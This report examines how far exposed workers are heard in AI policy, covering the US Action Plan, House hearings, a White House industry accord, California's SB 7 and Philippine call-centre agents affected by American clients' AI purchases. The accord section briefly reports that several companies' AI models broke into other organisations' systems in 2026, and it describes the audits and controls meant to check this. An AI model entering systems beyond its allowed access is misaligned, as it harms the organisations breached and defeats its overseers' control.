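In January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for suggestions. The White House (2025) listed academia, industry groups, private companies and state, local and tribal governments among those it wanted to hear from. It did not list unions, although anyone could reply until 15 March.

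The office published 10,068 replies. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by a Washington think tank, attributes 9,313 of them to individuals and 721 to organisations. IAPP's *AI in every home*, by an association of privacy professionals, attributes 755 to organisations, which is the number of replies IFP did not attribute to individuals.

IFP sorted the organisations into ten types and described what seven of them, including think tanks, industry associations and AI developers, tended to ask for. Neither unions nor women's organisations are among the seven, so the analysis doesn't show what either group wanted. IFP also used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the organisations' comments, and tagged 1,129 with infrastructure and 662 with talent and education. The talent and education tag covers immigration and school lessons on AI as well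 as retraining for displaced workers, so the number of recommendations about lost jobs must be below 662.

### Why counting comments doesn't measure influence

The number of people who raised an issue in public comments was a poor guide to its place in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. About 95% of the individuals who commented wrote about AI and copyright, in nearly 9,000 comments, but the plan does not mention copyright. Only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, yet it became one of the plan's main concerns, and Trump signed an executive order on it the day the plan came out.

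Counting comments also gives each one the same weight. The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million union members, but its comment would count the same as two angry lines from someone using a pseudonym. IFP judged more than 90% of the individuals' comments to be very short and without substance. An official who wanted usable proposals could reasonably have set most of them aside.

Getting what you asked for does not prove influence either. Many companies asked for faster construction of data centres, and the plan promises it, but Trump had already promoted Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, at the White House before the call for comments opened. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. A better test would be whether the administration accepted requests it had previously opposed. By that standard, supporters of privacy legislation and of limits on high-risk AI did badly,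 because IAPP found that both were among the organisations' most common requests but that the plan included neither.

### What the plan offers workers

The plan describes its approach as a "worker-first AI agenda". Its main proposals are:

- more AI training in schools, apprenticeships and federal job programmes, and guidance on tax relief for employers' AI courses;
- a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs;
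- rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, where money is available;
- training for the trades that build and run data centres, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians.

The plan therefore covers job losses, and the research hub could answer some questions that payroll data leave unanswered. IAPP reports that Amazon and Google were among the commenters who asked for reskilling. But the plan is advisory, and IAPP doubts whether agencies being restructured can carry out these tasks. The plan also leaves the decision to deploy AI entirely to employers and does not require them to inform or consult staff.

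The plan gives the trades more specific help than it gives office workers. It names occupations that will need more people, including electricians, nearly all of whom are men. It has no comparable programme for secretaries or payroll clerks, who would have to lose their jobs before they qualified for help as displaced workers.

### Who testified on AI at work

On 3 February 2026 a subcommittee of the House Education and Workforce Committee held a hearing called "Adopting AI at Work". ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from an association for vocational education, lists four witnesses:

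- Bradford Kelley of Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers;
- David Walton of Fisher Phillips, another employers' law firm;
- Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets;
- Tanya Goldman, a fellow at an organisation called Workshop.

Two of the four were women, but none came from a union or did one of the exposed jobs. Democrats on the committee stressed the risk of displacement and of misuse by employers, while Republicans stressed AI's benefits for the economy.

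The hearing was part of a series called "Building an AI-Ready America", so the witnesses at other sessions can help show whether it was representative. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) names the witnesses at the opening session, and House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) names those at two later ones.

| Hearing | Companies, employers' groups and their lawyers | Others |
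|---|---|---|
| 14 January | OpenAI; MagicSchool AI | Center for Democracy & Technology; a University of Texas law fellow |
| 3 February | Littler Mendelson; Fisher Phillips | Mercatus Center; Workshop |
| 11 February | Mason Contractors Association; National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors; Samsara | National Employment Law Project |
| 15 April | Ogletree Deakins; CHRO Association | Advancing American Freedom; We Build Progress |

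Nine of the 16 witnesses came from companies, employers' groups or law firms that represent employers. None was a serving union official. The closest was Sara Steffens, a former senior officer of the Communications Workers of America, which has many call-centre members. She testified for We Build Progress in April, according to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

The majority party in the House chooses most witnesses, which explains why employers had more of them. Unions had none, although the Democrats could have invited a union official or a bank clerk as one of their own witnesses. They seem to have preferred policy experts, who are used to answering hostile questions and can speak about more than one workplace.

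### The employers' case at the hearing

Walton's written statement, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (2026), contains the most detailed argument for the employers' side. He expects AI to increase total employment, even though it will take over some tasks. He reasons that AI makes knowledge work cheaper, so customers buy more of it and firms need more people to supply it. He calls this Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

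Walton cites a 66% average gain in workers' performance from AI tools. His footnote shows that this combines three very different results: 13.8% for customer support agents, 59% for people writing business documents and 126% for programmers. If support agents handle 13.8% more enquiries an hour, a call centre needs about 12% fewer of them unless enquiries rise by 13.8%. Walton's argument is much weaker for call-centre agents than for programmers, because companies may well order much more software if it becomes cheaper, but customers don't ring their bank more often when a call costs the bank less. His argument would also still be correct if total employment rose while clerical employment fell.

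Walton agrees with the unions on one point, the value of consulting workers. He told the committee that the smartest employers ask workers about AI tools that affect them, and that some put employee representatives on their AI committees. He warned that employers who don't involve staff will lose good employees. The risk of losing staff may deter an employer who is short of programmers, but it won't deter one who wants fewer receptionists.

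Most of the committee's Republicans wanted employers to lead. Tim Walberg, the chair, said at the first hearing that the goal should be to help schools, employers and training providers keep pace, not to rush into sweeping new rules, according to WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026). The fifth hearing, on 4 March, focused on the case for training led by employers instead of the federal government. This closely matched the Action Plan and the Labor Department's February framework for AI literacy, according to Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce* (2026).

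### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no legal force. At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

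The one-page text asks each company for four things, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes:

1. internal controls, for example to track what a model can do in biology and to stop it launching cyberattacks;
2. a dedicated team to run those controls;
3. an outside auditor to check that they work;
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

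The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to set up the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for a first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

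Only company leaders signed the accord, and none of its four parts concerns jobs. The auditors will check, for example, whether a model enters computer systems it shouldn't. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this aim from a White House statement. A model could pass every check and still take over answering all of a bank's phone calls, and if anything, passing would make it easier for the bank to buy the model.

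The agreement is narrow for good reason. Several of these companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during 2026, and people who understand computer security were better placed to respond than workers such as payroll clerks. The same limits are harder to justify for the task force, which has a broader remit. At its first official meeting in October, it commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*), but not in jobs.

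Unlike employers, the six companies could report how often their models automate tasks in each occupation and how often they assist with them, because they know how customers use the models. Anthropic already publishes such figures. If the accord had asked the other five to do so, the Labor Department's research hub would have had much better data.

### California's bill on automated decisions

With little federal regulation of AI, unions have turned to the states. In 2025, legislators in more than 40 states introduced over 350 bills on AI and work, according to *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) by the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions.

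One of the most ambitious state bills was California's SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote it and the state's union federation sponsored it. It would have required employers to tell workers in writing before using an automated system for decisions such as pay, scheduling or discipline. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone, and let workers ask for the data the system had used about them.

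Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition of an automated system was broad enough to include ordinary scheduling software. They predicted that small firms would spend time and money on notices about harmless tools, and argued that existing discrimination law already applied to decisions made with AI.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the worry about misuse but accepted much of the employers' case, calling the notice rules unfocused and the restrictions too broad. He also wanted to see first how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked. Those rules give businesses until January 2027 to start telling people about some automated decisions, including employment decisions.

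The governor's objection that SB 7 was too broad is reasonable, and German employers similarly complain that works councils must approve every program with a log file. But it was an argument for a narrower bill, and McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. For clerks, the main problem was that SB 7, like the EU's high-risk list, covered software that manages workers but not software that does their work.

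The AFL-CIO's campaign in the states has similar priorities. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that the federation is pressing legislatures to stop AI from monitoring workers and from making health care decisions without human oversight. These measures would help nurses but would not protect office workers' jobs.

States may also have less freedom to act. The Action Plan tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and a later executive order directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Either could discourage a state from passing a successor to SB 7, even if the courts never strike down such a law.

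### Fast adoption or a right to bargain

The Trump administration holds that workers gain most if employers adopt AI quickly and staff learn to use it. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would make workers more productive and that he expected them to earn higher wages. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler calls AI the greatest threat to jobs, and Trump disagrees, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), an article in the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden.

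Through its Workers First Initiative on AI, the AFL-CIO seeks stronger bargaining rights, training, openness about the systems employers use, human oversight of important decisions, and a role for workers in developing the technology. The federation's own poll found that more than three in four workers support each protection it asked about. The questions did not mention trade-offs such as slower growth or higher prices, so some of that support might disappear in a real debate.

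Both sides want training, but they differ over whether workers lose from AI mainly because they lack skills or because they have no power over how employers use it. If skills are the problem, the administration is right, and Hyman and colleagues' evidence that public training raised the earnings of exposed workers supports its position. But an AI course does little for a secretary whose employer has decided it needs no secretaries, because the course gives her no say in that decision. The Roosevelt Institute also cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that most of the gains from automation went to the owners of capital.

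The bargaining rights in the AFL-CIO's programme help workers who have a union, but few staff in finance and insurance do. The Roosevelt Institute cites Brookings researchers who call this the "Great Mismatch", because AI is advancing fastest in the sectors where unions are weakest. Unless unions can recruit in those sectors, the programme will mostly help workers who are already better protected.

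Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would help workers without a union. It would tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and more support for people who lose their jobs. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). The bill would fund the retraining that the Action Plan only recommends, though most of the help would still arrive after the employer had decided.

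### Which unions the White House hears

Some unions have influence over federal AI policy, but they mostly represent construction workers. According to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026), data centres accounted for all the growth in private non-residential construction spending in July 2026. A coalition of 14 building unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and unions for electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight bans on new data centres. Construction workers have good reasons to support the boom, since their work is often irregular and it has brought longer hours and hundreds of new apprenticeships in northern Virginia alone.

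Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued in September that unions should unite against data centres because of what the technology inside them does to jobs. The AFL-CIO represents unions on both sides of this dispute, and Mills Rodrigo thinks this explains why its leaders have not joined the popular opposition to data centres. The AFT supports Kelly's bill but also has a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers.

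Even if the task force had a union seat, it might not go to someone who represented clerks. If the White House invited one union leader, the head of a building union would be the easiest choice, because those unions already agree with the administration about data centres.

### Washington and California under the four tests

| Test | Action Plan | House hearing | Accord | SB 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
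| Scope | Jobs covered, mainly through training | Displacement discussed | Jobs not covered | Decisions about workers, not their replacement |
| Presence | Anyone could comment; unions not on the list of invitees | No union witness | Companies and officials only | Unions sponsored the bill |
| Say | Consultation by written comment | None for exposed workers | None | Would have given workers information |
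| Effect | Training is in the plan, but companies also wanted it | No known change | None | The governor vetoed it |

Exposed workers are poorly represented in federal AI policy, but so are many other people. The artists and writers who sent thousands of comments got nothing on copyright, and warehouse workers had no more part in the accord than receptionists did. Much of this is because the administration prefers voluntary agreements and consults the companies it wants to work with, which affects men and women alike.

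The construction trades are the exception, and comparing them with clerical work suggests that the plan gives clerical workers' interests too little weight. Construction workers are mostly men, AI is creating work for them, and the plan provides training for their occupations by name. Clerical workers are mostly women, and many of them would struggle to recover from losing a job, yet the plan has nothing specifically for them. The government has a neutral reason to train electricians, since it needs them to build data centres and has no such need for more clerks. But this doesn't explain why it waits until clerks have lost their jobs before offering them retraining. The Labor Department could already use Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity to find the towns where these workers are concentrated, and offer them courses while they are still employed.

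## Call-centre workers in the Philippines

American companies decide whether many call-centre jobs in Manila continue. Unlike the American clerks whom federal policy overlooks, the agents who hold these jobs cannot vote in the United States and have no senators there to write to.

### An industry with foreign customers

In business process outsourcing (BPO), a company pays a contractor to answer its customers' calls, process its records or do other office work. IBPAP, the Philippine industry's association, reports in *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* that the industry had 1.89 million workers and $40.3 billion in revenue in 2025. Contact centres, which deal with customers by phone, email or chat, employed 1.68 million of those workers, according to Newsbytes.PH (2026). IBPAP's head of research, quoted in the Manila newspaper Malaya, said that 70% of the industry's clients are from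 North America.

IBPAP's employment totals may be too high. BusinessWorld's *Reluctance to integrate AI leaves BPO workers even more vulnerable* cites a government survey that counted about 849,000 employees in 2021, while IBPAP reports 1.57 million for 2022. A year's growth can't explain that gap, so the two probably define the industry differently. IBPAP's figures are therefore more reliable for the trend in employment than for the total.

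Women are probably a modest majority of call-centre workers. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Women workers dominate in business process outsourcing* put their share at 58.8% in an early survey, when call centres employed only about 48,000 people. InsiderPH's *Women lead workforce shift as TELUS Digital embraces AI future* (2026) gives 54% for one large contractor. If the national share lies between the two, contact centres employ between 0.9 and 1 million women.

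The best national estimate of exposure comes from the ILO, which applied its global index to Philippine employment data. Its *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) puts 28.1% of Philippine jobs in occupations with more than minimal exposure, compared with 22.9% across South-East Asia. Women in the Philippines are three to four times as likely as men to work in the most exposed occupations. An earlier ILO brief put the exposed share of Philippine jobs at 27.2%, or 12.7 million workers, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). Singapore's share is much higher, at 42.2%, despite that headline.

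In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) estimate that about a third of Philippine workers are highly exposed to AI, and that AI is likely to help about 60% of these workers in their jobs. That leaves roughly 13% of the workforce highly exposed without that advantage. Outsourcing had the largest share of jobs at risk of displacement of any sector.

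### Growth with lower expectations

Contact-centre employment has kept growing so far. It rose by 4% in 2025, and the workers' employers' association expects it to grow another 2.8% in 2026. But in July 2026 IBPAP cut its targets for 2028, citing AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026).

| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
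|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.89 million | $40.3 billion | $21,300 |
| 2026, forecast | 1.94 million | $42.3 billion | $21,800 |
| 2028, downside scenario | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |
| 2028, best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |

In the downside scenario, revenue would grow by 7% while the industry lost 40,000 jobs. The three sets of figures for 2028 imply almost the same revenue per worker, so IBPAP seems to have cut its job target because it expects less business, not because it expects each worker to bring in more revenue. The lower forecast could still be an effect of AI if clients buy software instead of hiring a contractor.

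The economist JC Punongbayan argues in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the lower target partly corrects an unrealistic plan, since the old one required growth of about 9.6% a year. He also warns that rising employment can hide displacement, because firms may cut some jobs while adding others, or might have hired more without AI. The ILO found no large-scale job losses in the region's highly exposed occupations, but did find weaker job growth among young workers in some of them.

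### From a software purchase to a dismissal

Suppose an American phone company pays a contractor in Manila for the work of 1,000 agents, then buys an AI agent that can handle 30% of the calls.

| Step | Who decides | What the staff in Manila get | Main source of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company buys the AI agent | Its managers in the US | Nothing | No law gives them a say |
| It sends the contractor fewer calls | The same managers | Nothing | The contract between the two firms |
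| The contractor moves agents to other clients' work | The contractor | Instructions | Employment contracts and Philippine labour law |
| It puts others on "floating status", usually without pay | The contractor | A wait of up to six months | Philippine Labor Code |
| It dismisses those it cannot place | The contractor | A month's written notice and severance pay | Article 298 of the Labor Code |

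The phone company might have to bargain over the effects of the AI agent if it had unionised call centres in the United States, but it has no such duty to the workers in Manila, who are employed by another firm. Their employer may have had no part in the purchase, and it tells them only after the calls have gone. Article 298 requires it to notify the workers and the labour department, but not to discuss alternatives. People Matters, a publication for personnel managers, reports complaints from labour organisations that Philippine law regulates layoffs but offers little guidance on consulting staff about AI.

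Severance pay depends on the reason the contractor records for a dismissal. The minimum is a month's pay for each year of service if the reason is redundancy or "labor-saving devices", and half that if it is cuts to prevent losses. An agent with six years' service who earns about 36,700 pesos a month, the industry average in the 2021 survey, would get at least 220,000 pesos in the first case and 110,000 in the second.

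Gariando (2026), a law student, asks whether AI can lawfully count as a labour-saving device under this article. In the example, the contractor never installed the device, so it would probably record a redundancy, and the labour department would have no reason to connect the dismissals with AI. In Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, a worker called Jose says his firm automated reports, froze hiring and moved people between departments, then recorded the job losses as redundancies. Jose thinks no company would write "due to AI" on the form. His is only one account, but the law gives employers little reason to mention AI.

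A 2026 dispute that did not concern AI shows how trouble with one client can affect a contractor's staff. Castor's *'MASS JOB CUTS': BPO workers seek DOLE probe into TTEC layoffs* reports that staff on the Verizon account at TTEC, an American contractor, accused managers of manipulating customer surveys and the company of blaming frontline staff when this came to light. The BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN) collected more than 200 testimonies and estimated that the job cuts affected at least 1,500 people. Some said the company had pressed them to resign or left them on floating status with no clear end. In May, more than 60 filed an illegal dismissal complaint against TTEC, their employer, but they have no obvious way to question Verizon's decisions.

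### How workers try to be heard

BIEN, an association of call-centre and digital workers, cannot negotiate a collective agreement with a contractor as a recognised workplace union can. Its president, Mylene Cabalona, says workers generally welcome technology that makes their jobs easier. In Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, she describes software that scores calls automatically and has replaced quality-assurance staff. Employers reassigned hundreds of them, put them on floating status or ended their jobs.

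Those who remain may have to work faster. The same article reports that agents now have 170 seconds for tasks that used to allow 200, which means about 18% more tasks an hour. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes workers in Davao who rely on AI to reply faster and improve their grammar, but worry that it will eventually replace them.

BIEN wants employers to tell workers how AI will affect their jobs, and wants the government to regulate its use and pay for more retraining. In 2025 it also demanded an entry-level wage of 36,000 pesos a month, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippines BPO workers demand higher wages, AI safeguards*. That is close to the industry's average wage in 2021.

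Organising is difficult, and People Matters notes that unions have a relatively low presence in the industry. Even a strong union at one contractor would face an employer that did not choose the software and a client that could send its calls to another firm. Workers also risk their jobs by speaking out. BIEN's allies formed a coalition, Code AI, after an employer fired a worker who had talked to a journalist. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino workers demand AI bill for job protection* reports that the coalition wants a law on AI and jobs that also protects free speech. A bill in the previous Philippine Congress, the Protection of Labor Against Artificial Intelligence Automation Act, lapsed in 2025.

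IBPAP expects AI to upgrade the work. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that IBPAP's strategy has shifted from adding staff to building skills for AI and more valuable services. Jack Madrid, its outgoing president, told the Inquirer that the industry spends roughly $1.4 billion a year on training, which is about $740 per worker. Some evidence supports IBPAP's view. In a study that Punongbayan cites, less experienced customer support agents gained the most from AI assistance.

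Punongbayan doubts that training alone will be enough, and asks what workers are supposed to train for. He wants the industry to judge courses by whether people find jobs, keep them and earn more, rather than by how much money is spent. He also notes that beginners learn on the simple calls that AI takes over first, so firms may run short of the experienced staff that the plan requires.

### The Keep Call Centers in America Act

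American call-centre workers, most of whom are also women, have spent years losing jobs to countries such as the Philippines. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* in July 2025 to discourage this. Its main terms are:

- An employer must give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before it moves a call centre abroad, or at least 30% of a centre's volume. The fine is up to $10,000 a day.
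- The department publishes a list of employers that do this. They stay on it for up to five years and cannot get new federal grants or guaranteed loans.
- An employer that already has a grant or loan pays 8.3% of the money received for each month on the list, and loses the award after a year.
- Contractors must do all call-centre work for the federal government in the United States.
- Companies must tell customers if an agent is abroad or if they are dealing with AI, and transfer anyone who asks to a person in the United States.

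An employer that had received $10 million in awards would pay a penalty of $830,000 a month, or nearly the whole sum over a year.

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* has not left the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's page on the bill showed no activity after its referral there. The Communications Workers of America was still campaigning for it in October 2026, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, which says that Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws. Unless the federal bill passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

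The bill does little to stop AI from replacing American agents. It lists employers that move work abroad but not those that give it to software, so a company that wanted to cut costs would have a new reason to choose AI over workers in Manila. The right to reach a person would preserve some American jobs. In the phone company example, though, callers who gave up on the AI agent and asked for a person would go to an American, so the staff in Manila would also lose some of the remaining 70% of calls.

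The bill would not require employers to consult their American workers either. The 120 days' notice of a move goes to the Labor Department. The department may waive the ban on grants to prevent substantial job losses in the United States, but not to prevent losses abroad.

A legislature can reasonably put its own voters first, and American agents had no say when their jobs moved abroad. IBPAP's head of research doubted that many jobs would return, because the United States lacks the workers to fill them. He speaks for employers who would lose the business, and AT&T's plans since then give reason to question his view. *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027* (Keith, 2026) reports that the company will use American employees, many of them in union jobs, to serve its home internet, home phone and postpaid wireless customers by the end of 2027.

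Regulators may act before Congress does. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026) summarises rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed in March 2026. They would apply only to communications companies, but the FCC asked for views on limiting the volume of calls that foreign centres handle. Unity Connect's *Philippine BPO Sector Braces as U.S. Moves to Pull Call Center Jobs* reports that IBPAP and two American business groups sent a joint paper opposing the plan. BIEN and a labour rights group, CTUHR, responded to the Senate bill by asking the Philippine government to create more jobs, according to CTUHR's *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees* (2025).

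### Manila's agents under the four tests

| Test | AI purchase in the United States | Job cuts in Manila | US measures on foreign call centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nothing obliges the client to consider the contractor's staff | Notice and severance, but not the purchase | American jobs |
| Presence | None | A union at few firms; BIEN has no formal seat | American unions and both countries' employers |
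| Say | None | Information, a month ahead | None beyond a public comment process |
| Effect | No known change | No known change | No known change because of Philippine workers |

No other group of employees in these cases is represented worse than call-centre agents in Manila. Male agents there have the same grievance as women, so the failure comes more from outsourcing and borders than from sex. Being foreign only partly explains it, because IBPAP is also foreign but had the money, organisation and American partners to present its case to the FCC. The Commonwealth Bank staff who kept their jobs had a union, a national tribunal and an employer that had chosen the software itself. Agents in Manila usually have no union, and their tribunal has no power over the American client.

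### What a right to be heard across borders would require

A cross-border right would first have to bind the client, since the contractor often learns of the decision too late to change it. Existing international rules mostly don't do this. Under the OECD's guidelines, multinational companies should give reasonable notice of changes with major effects on jobs, but only to representatives of their own employees. Teleperformance, a French contractor with large operations in the Philippines, signed an agreement with the international federation UNI Global Union in 2022 on its staff's right to organise. The agreement could help agents form a union, but it does not bind Teleperformance's clients.

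The Senate bill's notice rule could be adapted to cover automation. The bill would require a client to give 120 days' notice before moving 30% of a centre's calls abroad. A client could give the same notice before moving 30% of them to software, and send it to staff representatives at the contractor as well as to a government department. In the example, the contractor and its agents would have four months to look for work from other clients, agree on training or question the forecast. A country could write this duty into law for companies based there, or a union could press large clients to put it in their service contracts.

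The agents would also need representatives they had chosen, with protection against dismissal for speaking up. Philippine courts would struggle to enforce the duty against a company in Texas, so the agents would need access to a court or regulator in the client's country. If only a few clients accepted the duty, their competitors could cut costs faster, which is a reason for applying it to all large companies at once.

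The right could not be a veto, because the same calls also affect American agents and customers. Each country's workers would also need separate seats, because the Communications Workers of America could hardly represent agents in Manila while campaigning to move their work back to the United States.
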